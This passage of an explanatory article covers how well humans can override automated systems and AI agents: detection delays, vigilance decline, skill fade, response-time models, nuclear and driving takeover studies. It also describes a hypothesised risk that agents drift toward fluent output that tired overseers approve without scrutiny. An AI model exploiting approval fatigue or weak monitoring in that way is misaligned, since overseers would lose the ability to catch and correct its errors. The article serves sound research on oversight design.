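# Human override reliability: how intervention slows, how manual control decays, and how both are measured and repaired

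## What a human override is, and the steps between a fault and its correction

A human override is a person's action that stops, corrects or takes over what an automated system is doing. Chemical plants, airliners and partly self-driving cars rely on overrides, and so do AI agents, which are AI models that can act through connected tools, files or accounts. In all of these, the machine does the routine work and a person stands by in case it goes wrong. Companies and regulators often point to that person as the reason the arrangement is safe. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have doubted this for decades, largely because standing by is a hard job. Agents make these doubts more pressing because, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes, an agent that works with less supervision has more room to misread what its user wanted and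 act on the misreading.

### From the fault to its correction

In an invented case, a wholesaler has an AI agent pay its suppliers. At 10:00 the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and starts queuing payments to the wrong account. The bank will release the queue at 11:00, and after that the money will be hard to get back. At 10:04 a yellow line appears on the supervisor's dashboard, showing that the bank details on several payments differ from last month's. The supervisor is sorting out a customer's credit note on another screen and doesn't see the line until 10:31. It takes her until 10:40 to work out that the agent has the wrong supplier and that the right one hasn't changed banks. She hesitates for three more minutes because the same queue holds an overdue rent payment. She presses pause at 10:44, but the agent is in the middle of a batch and the queue doesn't freeze until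 10:49.

The fault begins, a signal appears, the person notices it, understands it, decides, gives the order, and the order takes effect. The intervention latency is the time from the start of the fault until the human action takes effect, here 49 minutes. The time window is the time from the start of the fault until the harm it would cause if nobody acted, here 60 minutes. Her order took effect in time, but she took 27 of the 49 minutes to notice the signal, and if the credit note had kept her busy for another quarter of an hour, the money would have gone.

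Override reliability is the probability that a needed override happens, is the right one and takes effect within the time window. It can't be measured from a single fault. Suppose the same fault occurred on a hundred mornings, and the operator froze the right queue before the eleven o'clock deadline on seventy of them, paused the wrong agent on five, and did nothing in time on twenty-five. Her override reliability would be 70 per cent. The twenty-five faults that needed a human action and got none within the window are called missed interventions.

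The last five minutes of the delay came from the control plane, not from her. The control plane is the software layer that grants an agent its permissions, routes its actions and carries orders such as pause, stop and revoke. The real suppliers still need to be paid during the freeze, so someone has to fall back on manual control, which means doing the task without the automation. Here, that involves logging in to the bank, finding out which invoices have already gone through and entering the rest. Manual control degrades when people lose the skill, the tools or their current knowledge of the situation. Even an experienced bookkeeper can do little if only the agent still has a working bank login.

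Aviation specialists divide the process between a fault and its correction into similar steps. NASA slides on cockpit automation distinguish between failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and losing hand-flying skill. The slides attribute the failure to understand partly to passivity, because pilots who no longer actively respond have a weaker grasp of the aircraft's state.

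That scheme barely covers the decision to intervene and whether the intervention is obeyed, and organisations can cause failures at those steps too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), adopts four conditions for effective human oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the system must give the operator a means of intervening, and the operator must have the relevant information, freedom to use the override, and intentions that fit the role. Its Polish example shows that operators can have formal authority to override without being free to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when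 to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser in such an office could notice and understand a wrong classification and still leave it unchanged.

People use the word "oversight" both for stepping in and for checking afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them and creating incentives to avoid the next one. The wholesaler's monthly audit is oversight, while the pause button and a payment limit written into the agent's permissions are controls. The yellow line on the dashboard is a kind of oversight, and Manheim and Homewood stress that such oversight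 can prevent harm only if there is also a control to act on it. They concede that the boundary depends on how the system is described. Quality inspection at the end of a production line counts as oversight of the line, or as a control inside a larger system that includes the inspector. The EDPS uses "human oversight" more broadly, for live monitoring together with the ability to intervene. The narrower usage is more helpful for override reliability, because an organisation can have a great deal of after-the-fact oversight and no working control.

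### Approving, watching and taking over

The wholesaler could have required the agent to get the supervisor's approval before every payment. A delay on her part would then have held up payments but lost no money, and the danger would have been that she approved a bad payment carelessly. People also use the term "human in the loop" for the arrangement she actually had, in which the agent pays unless she objects and a bad payment goes through if she doesn't respond.

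Requiring approval is probably the safer design for a handful of large payments, but it becomes less reliable when an agent asks all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a state known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, makes this worse and affects experts as well as novices. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell markedly, whatever their experience. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that organisations can reduce the bias, but that a human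 in the loop cannot prevent every accident or error.

Some users change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on the company's own analysis of its coding agent, experienced users moved towards automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They may be using their attention better, but more now depends on their noticing problems.

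A takeover, in which a person resumes the task by hand, can likewise begin in two ways. The system may request it, as when an agent halts at unfamiliar bank details and calls the supervisor. She doesn't have to detect the problem, but she must still understand it and perform the task acceptably, which takes longer than answering the call. Or the person must start the takeover unprompted because the system gives no sign of trouble. The wholesaler's agent had matched a name to an account, so nothing prompted it to stop. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over when a case is unusual. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers built no mechanism for passing the decision to a human. Takeover requests therefore help with the faults that the designers foresaw, while the person must notice the others without a prompt.

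### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known paper in the field, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), examines that last division of labour in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them an arbitrary collection of tasks they do not know how to automate. These are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

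Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, starting with fine timing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After long enough spent monitoring, an experienced operator controls the process like an inexperienced one. He then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections. Because something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, he should be more skilled and less busy than average when he takes over, but he is likely to be neither.

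Knowledge of the process also fades without use, because people more easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those running a plant by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

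Later researchers call this second kind of knowledge situation awareness: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates the problem as an "automation conundrum", in which adding automation and making it more reliable leaves the people overseeing it less aware of critical information and less able to take over. She adds that people judge their own awareness poorly. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, their ratings of it corresponded very poorly with objective measures. Supervisors who wrongly believe they understand the situation may therefore see no reason to check it more closely.

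Bainbridge thought watching, one half of the job, was close to impossible for two reasons. One is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. She concluded from early experiments that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The data show a somewhat milder decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces curves from three laboratories over watches of 80 to 120 minutes. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 per cent, and in the other two from around 70 to just over 50. But those signals came about thirty times an hour, and a payments supervisor may wait weeks for one. In the original studies of the 1940s, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging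 people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Her other reason is that the operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than he does, but now asks him to check its decisions. At most he can judge whether the results look acceptable.

*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and on observation of plants, and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the findings it cites run against its argument. In one, manual control was better for a single simple loop, but an autopilot was better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft itself planned more with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore help the person who has to intervene, if it takes over the right part of the workload. Bainbridge also did not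 think a human override suited every fault. She wanted shutdown to be automatic where it is simple and cheap, and thought only a reliable automatic response would do where a failure unfolds within seconds. For other faults, she wanted operators to practise, either through a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

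Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. They write that the person approving an agent's plan has to judge every step as an expert in the task, while using the agent means doing less of the task. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. This is a good answer about workload, but their support for lasting loss of skill comes from early studies and users' own accounts, and is weaker than Bainbridge's support for her point about hand skills.

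### Why a decline stays hidden

If the wholesaler's supervisor slowly got worse at her job, the company might not find out for years. Her override is a standby function, so its failure shows only when someone needs it or tests it. If two faults a year require her to step in and she stops only half of such faults, she still has a one in four chance of a year without a miss, so her employer can learn very little from a clean record.

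Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval log has the same weakness, because it proves only that somebody pressed the button. Mitchell and colleagues suggest timing reviews and watching for two warning signs, which are that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or that they don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. The second sign seems stronger, since practice alone can make a careful reviewer faster.

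The number of interventions is the most misleading figure. Suppose the agent makes twenty errors in January and the supervisor stops eighteen, but in June she stops only nine. The agent may have improved, making ten errors of which she still caught 90 per cent. Or it may still have made twenty, of which she caught fewer than half. The log shows nine interventions in both cases, and a manager who hopes for good news will assume the agent improved.

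Vigilance researchers met the same ambiguity in the laboratory. When observers detect fewer signals, they may have become less able to tell a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. To separate the two, researchers also count false alarms, which fall when observers become more reluctant but not necessarily when their discrimination worsens. However, the Dalhousie review points out that someone who has looked away for part of the watch also produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, a pattern hard to tell from a mixture of the other two. The supervisor's false alarms would be the times she paused the agent and found nothing wrong. If those have vanished along with the real catches, the agent may have improved, but she may also have grown more cautious about stopping payments, or she may not be looking.

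Developers can make matters worse if they treat approvals as a sign of good work and use them to train or select agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and the agents drift towards producing it. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent. If it did occur, errors would become harder to see, which would be a third reason for interventions to fall.

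No version of the log records how many faults there were to catch. The wholesaler can estimate that number in other ways, such as reconciling bank statements or following up suppliers' complaints. It can also plant harmless errors, known as seeded faults, and count how many the supervisor stops.

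## Models of whether a person can intervene in time

Engineers can calculate whether a person could intervene in time by comparing the time the person would need with the time available after a fault occurs, then accounting for other ways an intervention can fail. This gives an earlier answer than counting how many planted errors a supervisor catches, which can take months and can't be done before the system is in service.

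### Time needed and time available

Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, give a simple version of the comparison for aircraft and partly self-driving cars. Their "available operational time window" runs from the condition that triggers the need for action to the hazardous event, so it is the time window under another name. Their "time on procedure" runs from the same trigger until the person has averted the event:

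time on procedure = detection time + reaction time + machine response time

Detection time covers noticing, understanding and deciding. Reaction time is how long the person then takes to act, and machine response time is how long the equipment takes after that, such as braking time. For the wholesaler's supervisor, detection took 43 minutes, reaction took one minute and machine response took five minutes.

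Both times vary. The same operator following the same procedure is slower on some days, and the same hazard sometimes unfolds faster. A single comparison therefore says little, and Sherry and Bashatah look at how often the operator would be late over many repetitions:

probability of failure to complete = occasions when time on procedure exceeds the window ÷ all occasions

They propose that regulators approve a system for a given hazard only if this probability is below 0.1 per cent, but they do not derive that figure. For some hazards, no operator could meet that threshold. In seven of the ten rear-end crashes they examined, for instance, the driver could not have braked hard enough in the time left.

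To estimate how likely an operator is to intervene in time before anyone has used the system, analysts break the procedure into steps and give each step a range of likely times. The range depends on how often the operator performs the step and on how good the cue for it is. The best cue is in view, free of clutter and clearly labelled. With no cue, the operator has to remember the step. A computer then draws a time for each step, adds them up, repeats this many times and counts the runs that finish too late. Sherry and Bashatah tried using the language model Claude to turn a user manual into steps, but the steps omitted the most important part, the trigger that tells the operator to take over.

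### What an average response time conceals

Nobody responds in less than no time, but a few people take very long, so response times bunch at the short end and trail off in a long tail. A common description of this shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that it generally fits the recorded response times of nuclear operators better than other distributions do. Two numbers define it: the median, which half of the responses beat, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. From these follow

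mean = median × e^(spread² ÷ 2)

share late = 1 − Φ(ln(window ÷ median) ÷ spread)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If a fault leaves 180 seconds to respond, and an operator's response times are lognormal with a median of 60 seconds and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.8, her mean response is about 83 seconds, less than half the window. But the deadline is only ln(3) ÷ 0.8 = 1.37 standard deviations above her median on the log scale, so she is late 8.5 per cent of the time. If a second dashboard to watch raises her median to 90 seconds and the spread stays the same, her mean becomes 124 seconds, still almost a minute inside the window, but she is late 19 per cent of the time. A manager who tracks only the mean would think she had time to spare in both cases.

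The spread matters as much as the median. Chang expresses it as the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. This ratio reached six in one set of operator experiments, but about two seems a reasonable bound for long tasks. A spread of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 3.7. The last two rows of the table below keep the first operator's median and use Chang's two ratios.

| Median response | Spread | Mean response | Share later than 180 s |
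|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.8 | 83 s | 8.5% |
| 90 s | 0.8 | 124 s | 19% |
| 60 s | 0.42 (ratio of 2) | 66 s | 0.5% |
| 60 s | 1.09 (ratio of 6) | 109 s | 16% |

An organisation that knows its operators' median response time but only guesses the spread could thus misjudge the probability of a late response by a factor of thirty. By the same arithmetic, Sherry and Bashatah's threshold is demanding. With a spread of 0.8, fewer than one response in a thousand is late only if the window is about twelve times the median, or roughly twelve minutes for an operator who typically needs one. If the window is much shorter, the designer has to speed up the response, slow down the harm or automate the action.

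The curve also assumes that every operator eventually responds, so it doesn't account for one who never looks at the screen. An average response time that leaves out these missed interventions will look even better.

### How nuclear engineers set a margin

Nuclear engineers have made this comparison for decades to decide which actions a plant may leave to its operators. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) has published several editions of a standard for these decisions. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 edition as a set of simple timing rules for choosing between an operator and an automatic protection system. The ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specifies minimum intervals, treating diagnosis separately from the operator's action. If the plant's design leaves operators less than the minimum, the safety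 analysis may not count on them and the action has to be automatic. The ANS warns against using these design figures as actual action times in procedures or training. The current edition, the ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), also covers how a plant validates and tracks its time limits.

A fire can disable the equipment that cools a nuclear reactor, and some plants rely on people to walk to another room and move breakers or valves by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that succeeds within the available time on one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under the varying conditions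 of a real fire.

To show that a manual action is feasible, the plant times a crew in a demonstration and compares the result with the time available. But a demonstration leaves out smoke, noise, water on the floor, fire hoses across the corridor and locked doors. In 2004 a panel of six experts estimated how much time such things would add. In one case, two operators had to realign a cooling system, which was assumed to take 24 minutes in a demonstration. The experts went through the task step by step and estimated totals between 28 and 46 minutes. In a harder version, three valves had closed by themselves and the operators had to find and reopen them. The demonstration time for this version was 32 minutes, and the experts' estimates ranged from 43 to 60 minutes.

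The panel settled on a factor of at least two, partly to leave time for people to correct their own mistakes. If the demonstration takes 20 minutes, the plant should have at least 40. The NRC includes this result to illustrate the reasoning and cautions that a factor of two is not a general rule. It also sets conditions for the timing to be meaningful. The people who carry out the action must have no other duties during the fire, such as fighting it, and crews should repeat the demonstration periodically if the action is complex. The panel also warned plants against choosing their most recently trained crew and letting it prepare.

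The lognormal curve can be used to check the factor of two. If the demonstrated time is the median, a window of twice that time matches the second operator's case above, with 90 seconds needed and 180 available, and 19 per cent of responses are late. With the narrower spread that Chang suggests for long tasks, 5 per cent are late. The true figure may be lower, because the panel wanted demonstrations to include the worst credible conditions, which would put the demonstrated time above the median. But Chang finds little data on tasks outside the control room, where all the fire actions take place. The factor of two is a careful judgement by six people, and there are too few timed responses to confirm it.

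The NRC also measures available time from the cue, whereas the time window starts earlier, at the fault. By the NRC's measure, the wholesaler's supervisor had 56 minutes and used 45. The difference between the two measures is small in this case, but if a fault produces no cue, the NRC's available time never starts, and an analyst has to count the fault somewhere else.

### Override reliability as a product

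Being in time is only one part of override reliability, which is a product of four probabilities:

override reliability = P(noticed) × P(in time) × P(right action) × P(order takes effect)

Each probability after the first applies only to the cases in which the earlier conditions held. Suppose the operator notices 95 per cent of faults. Her lognormal curve puts 91.5 per cent of her responses within the window. She chooses the right action in 90 per cent of those cases, and the pause function works 98 per cent of the time. The product is

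0.95 × 0.915 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.77

Every figure is at least 0.9, but their product is 0.77, so nearly one needed override in four fails. With the second dashboard, where responses are slower, the product drops to 0.68. Halving the share of wrong actions would raise the 0.77 by more than four percentage points, whereas a perfect pause function would raise it by less than two.

In a later method for nuclear plants, IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC uses a formula of the same form:

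overall error probability = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Pt is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure, which combines failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. In the example, Pt is 0.085 and Pc is 0.145, which gives an overall error probability of 0.22, excluding failures of the pause function itself. Analysts assess each kind of cognitive failure assuming the preceding stages succeeded. For instance, they estimate the probability of a wrong diagnosis for a crew that has already seen the alarm.

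When the probabilities are conditional in this way, their product is exact even if the steps are not independent. In practice, an analyst may take the noticing rate from one experiment and the timing from another, and guess the rest. Multiplying those figures is correct only if the steps are independent.

### Pause functions that fail without a sign

The last factor, 0.98, stands for a pause function that works when somebody presses it. On most days nobody does, so it can stop working unobserved, for instance when a software update removes a permission it depends on. Reliability engineers call this a hidden failure, and have an approximate formula for the share of time that a standby function spends in that condition:

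unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose a pause function fails silently 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. If the owner tests it yearly, the function is unavailable about 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10 per cent of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.2 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or under 1 per cent. The approximation is good as long as failures are rare within one interval (the exact figure for yearly tests is 9.4 per cent).

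With yearly testing, the last factor in the product would be at most about 0.90, and override reliability would fall from 0.77 to 0.70 even though the operator performed no worse. To justify the 0.98, the owner would have to test about every ten weeks.

The formula is also accurate only if each test finds every fault and someone repairs it at once. A monthly check that the pause button responds might not reveal whether payments stop. If that check finds only half of the failures, and the rest go undetected until a full yearly test, the function is unavailable more than 5 per cent of the time. For most new software the 0.2 is a guess, because a company that has just written its control plane has no record of silent failures. The formula suits people less well than equipment, because skill fades gradually and a drill may restore only part of it.

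### When many machines ask for help at once

So far we have assumed that an operator is free to deal with each fault. But companies that supervise many machines usually have a few operators share the work. Suppose there are 12 operators and each request takes one of them a minute. They can handle 720 requests an hour, so if 500 arrive evenly over the hour, hardly anyone waits. Now suppose 300 more arrive at once, as could happen if a power cut switched off the traffic lights in front of a fleet of driverless cars.

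The operators clear 12 requests a minute, or 720 an hour, so the last of the 300 waits 25 minutes. Ordinary requests keep arriving at 500 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 720 − 500 = 220 an hour and takes 300 ÷ 220 hours, or about 82 minutes, to clear.

If each request has a three-minute window, the operators reach 36 of the 300 in time. They are also late for nearly all of the roughly 600 requests, unrelated to the power cut, that arrive over the next 72 minutes. Yet at this volume around the clock, the average request that day would still take just under two minutes from arrival to answer.

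The handling time of one minute per request is the least certain number in the example. An event that makes hundreds of machines request help is probably unfamiliar, and unfamiliar requests take longer. If the handling time doubled, the 12 operators could manage only 360 requests an hour while 500 arrived, and the backlog would grow until the disturbance ended. Staffing for the burst is hardly practical, since more than a hundred operators would have to be on duty to answer all 300 requests within three minutes. It would help more if the machines had a safe state, a condition they can enter without human help and in which harm does not grow. For example, a car that has pulled over out of traffic can wait 25 minutes for an operator.

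### When to take control and when to give it back

A person can also take work away from an agent whose recent record looks bad, before an urgent fault occurs. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision, along with how closely to check the agent and when to let it work alone again.

The researchers start from the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters, because an error leaves false information that the agent then builds on. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location although its earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although the setup was in the code the agent had inspected. To test this idea, the researchers analysed two collections of logs, one of coding sessions and one of multi-step tasks with conflicting goals. In both, their model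 predicted errors in unseen runs better when it took earlier errors into account. They call the analysis exploratory and their error labels provisional, and the unseen coding sessions contained only 52 errors.

Their model of clustering is a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In simplified form,

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tₖ)

Here λ(t) is the error rate at time t and μ is the base rate. The sum runs over all past errors, at times tₖ, and φ is the extra risk that each one still adds, which fades over time. At any moment, either the agent works alone or a human directs the work with the agent's help. The second mode costs more, but the human's checking reduces φ. The controller tries to maximise the quality of the work minus the costs of operation and checking, a penalty for instability and a penalty for each handover.

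Yan and colleagues trained a control policy on simulated projects by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). In an example run, the policy became more likely to put the human in charge after the agent made errors. Once the human was in charge and no errors occurred, it reduced checking and became more likely to return the work to the agent. The practical addition to the models above is that two projects in equally good shape may warrant different supervision if one has just had a run of errors. This also gives a reason to keep checking for a while after repairing the visible damage.

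On its own measure, the policy did better than leaving the agent in charge throughout, and somewhat better than leaving the human in charge. But the share of time it gave the human depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in charge, that share was 0.9 per cent if errors triggered further errors half as strongly as in the base case, 46 per cent in the base case, and 74 per cent at one and a half times that strength. When the fixed cost of human work rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its base value, the human's share fell from 76 to 14 per cent. Higher handover fees made each party more likely to keep whatever control it started with. An organisation would have to measure these quantities before it could rely on such a model's results.

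The model is also unsuitable for emergencies, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Their controller sets the rate of switching but not when each switch happens. At a constant rate ν, the chance of a takeover within time h is 1 − e^(−νh). With a rate of one per two minutes, no takeover would occur within 180 seconds in 22 per cent of cases. They also assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly, and leave detection delays to future work. A handover in the model costs money but takes no time, so the human is fully competent from the first moment, which Bainbridge doubted. The benefit of checking is also an assumption, and no human supervisor took part in the simulation.

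### Guessed inputs and linked failures

Even in the nuclear industry, which has simulators and recorded exercises, much of the input to these models is judgement. Analysts typically enter a single value for the time a crew needs, and *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that this can mask the risk that comes from differences among crews and plant conditions. When the NRC wanted to know how best to estimate the time required and the time available, its contractors asked experts. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with six specialists, plus emailed answers from two more.

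In an older example from aviation, US guidance for flight tests has the test pilot wait before responding to a malfunction, to allow one second for detection and three for reaction. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three seconds to a 1968 circular, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. They add that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none.

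The time available is often estimated less reliably than the time required. Chang finds little information about how much the time available varies, and suggests using a fixed value until guidance exists. The NRC does this in a worked example, with a curve for the time required and a fixed limit of 60 seconds. Using a fixed value can underestimate the risk of a late response. If the first operator's 180 seconds is only a median, and the time available varies around it with a spread of 0.5, her share of late responses rises from 8.5 to 12 per cent. This calculation still assumes that the two times are independent. However, a fault that spreads quickly may also set off many alarms and be slow to diagnose, so responses would tend to be slowest when the least time is available. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, her share of late responses rises to 17 per cent.

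Speed and correctness are also linked. An operator pressed to respond sooner will be late less often but may choose the wrong action more often, so improving one factor of the product can worsen another. The timing data mix the two as well. The NRC defines the time required as the time a crew needs if it makes no cognitive error, but Chang points out that the recorded times include crews that opened the wrong procedure and later went back to the right one. An analyst who takes Pt from those records and then adds a separate Pc for wrong procedures counts some mistakes twice.

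Dependence between failures matters most when an organisation adds a second person as a safeguard. If two supervisors each have an override reliability of 0.77 and fail independently, both fail in 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5 per cent, of cases. If they share a dashboard and a pause function, however, both miss the fault when no warning appears, and neither can stop the agent when the function is broken. Only late responses and wrong choices remain independent, so both supervisors fail in about 10 per cent of cases.

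Chang lists five links that can make one failure lead to another in a sequence of human actions: the same equipment or function, closeness in time, the same people, the same location and the same procedure. Two payment supervisors at neighbouring desks could easily share four of them. The second supervisor would add more protection if she worked from the bank's own records and could block the payments there.

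## Experiments on taking over from automation

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in these models with measured times. The experimenter decides when the fault happens, what the person is doing then and how much time they have to respond. If one group responds later than another, the experimenter has good reason to attribute the delay to the conditions that differed between them. Most of the evidence concerns cars that drive themselves but require the driver to take over on request.

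### A typical simulator study

A volunteer practises driving in a mock-up of a car. The simulated car then drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while she watches a video. Some minutes later, a crashed vehicle blocks her lane, and a tone and a message prompt her to take over. The time budget is the time between this takeover request and the moment the car would reach the obstacle. It is often seven seconds, during which a car at this speed travels about 230 metres. She looks up, takes the wheel, works out what is wrong, and brakes or changes lanes. The researchers repeat the drive with other volunteers and vary the traffic, the time budget or the activity that the request interrupts.

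The simulator records when the driver first responds and how well she drives afterwards. For driving quality, *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* uses measures such as steering reversals per minute, the largest steering angle and the car's sideways deviation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, counts 38 indicators and finds no accepted standard. Whether a takeover counts as good can depend on which measure is used. For instance, a driver who never comes close to a collision looks safe, but may have managed it only by slamming on the brakes.

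The volunteers are often younger and better rested than the people who will use the system. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) reports measurements of the first seconds after a handover in 41 people from a university, whose average age was 23. They had kept to regular sleep and avoided alcohol and hard exercise the day before the test. People in a driving simulator also expect something to happen, so their takeover times are probably shorter than an unprepared driver's.

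### How long the first response takes

ISO 21959, which covers human performance in automated driving, defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues count it from the first conscious input, usually identified as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. They prefer this measure because the time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The two-degree threshold is still only a rough sign of conscious control, since a startled jerk of the wheel can exceed it.

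Both definitions measure takeover time from the request, so they leave out most of the delay in noticing a fault, which was the longest step for the wholesaler's supervisor.

In an earlier meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues summarise, the average takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Times were shorter in real cars, with a mean of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. If the manufacturers' drivers were mostly test drivers who were watching the road, that would explain part of the difference.

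Drivers respond more slowly in heavier traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other activity took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, presumably because they needed more time to check whether the next lane was free. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Age made no significant difference in that experiment, but in another, where drivers had been reading, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. Drivers who were watching a video responded to a visual signal alone in 2.42 seconds, and in 1.88 when the researchers added vibration.

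As with the nuclear operators, a few people take much longer than the rest. The young drivers in medium traffic took 3.32 seconds on average to make an input, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If their times were lognormal, about 12 per cent of them would have less than two seconds of a seven-second budget left to avoid the obstacle, including about 2 per cent who would run out of time before making any input.

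Drivers respond faster when they have less time to take over. In one study, they responded in 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and in 2.89 seconds when they had seven. But drivers under time pressure also tend to overreact and drive worse, so a quick response may mean that the designers allowed too little time. Rewarding supervisors for responding quickly could likewise make their responses worse.

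A very long budget also has drawbacks, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly worsen, but they have not fitted this curve to data.

### From the first response to competent control

A driver who has turned the wheel may not yet understand the situation. An online article by the AI company TinyFish misreads a systematic review when it claims that people need two to three times as long to understand the situation after responding as they took to respond. The article cites a 2026 review, and its description fits the one by Liang and colleagues, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025.

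Their figure concerns the "takeover buffer", which is extra time that a designer allows before the car reaches the limit of what its automation can handle:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues took ten studies that had recommended a time budget and subtracted the takeover time from each budget. The remaining buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, about 2.3 times the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This buffer is a recommended safety margin, and nobody had timed how long the drivers took to regain competent control.

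The figure is uncertain even as a margin, because it depends on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. One team compared budgets of four and seven seconds and recommended seven. That implies a buffer of just over five seconds, even if a six-second budget would have worked equally well.

Another experiment in the review comes closer to measuring what drivers need after they respond. The researchers compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions to a rate they had set in advance. But a driver can avoid a collision and still drive badly, so competent control may take longer.

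The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its length. In a simulator study of 79 people that TinyFish describes, drivers who had been reading or watching a video took the wheel as quickly as drivers who had been watching the road, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. This account is second-hand, from an article that misread another source, but it agrees with the finding that the time to regain the wheel hardly varies. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2022) studied such a decline in manual driving on a test track, and noted that nobody knows how far simulator findings apply to real driving.

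An organisation that logs only how fast its supervisors acknowledge an alert measures the part of the takeover that varies least. To find out how long they take to reach competent control, it has to define acceptable performance first and keep timing until they meet that standard.

### Faults that no alarm announces

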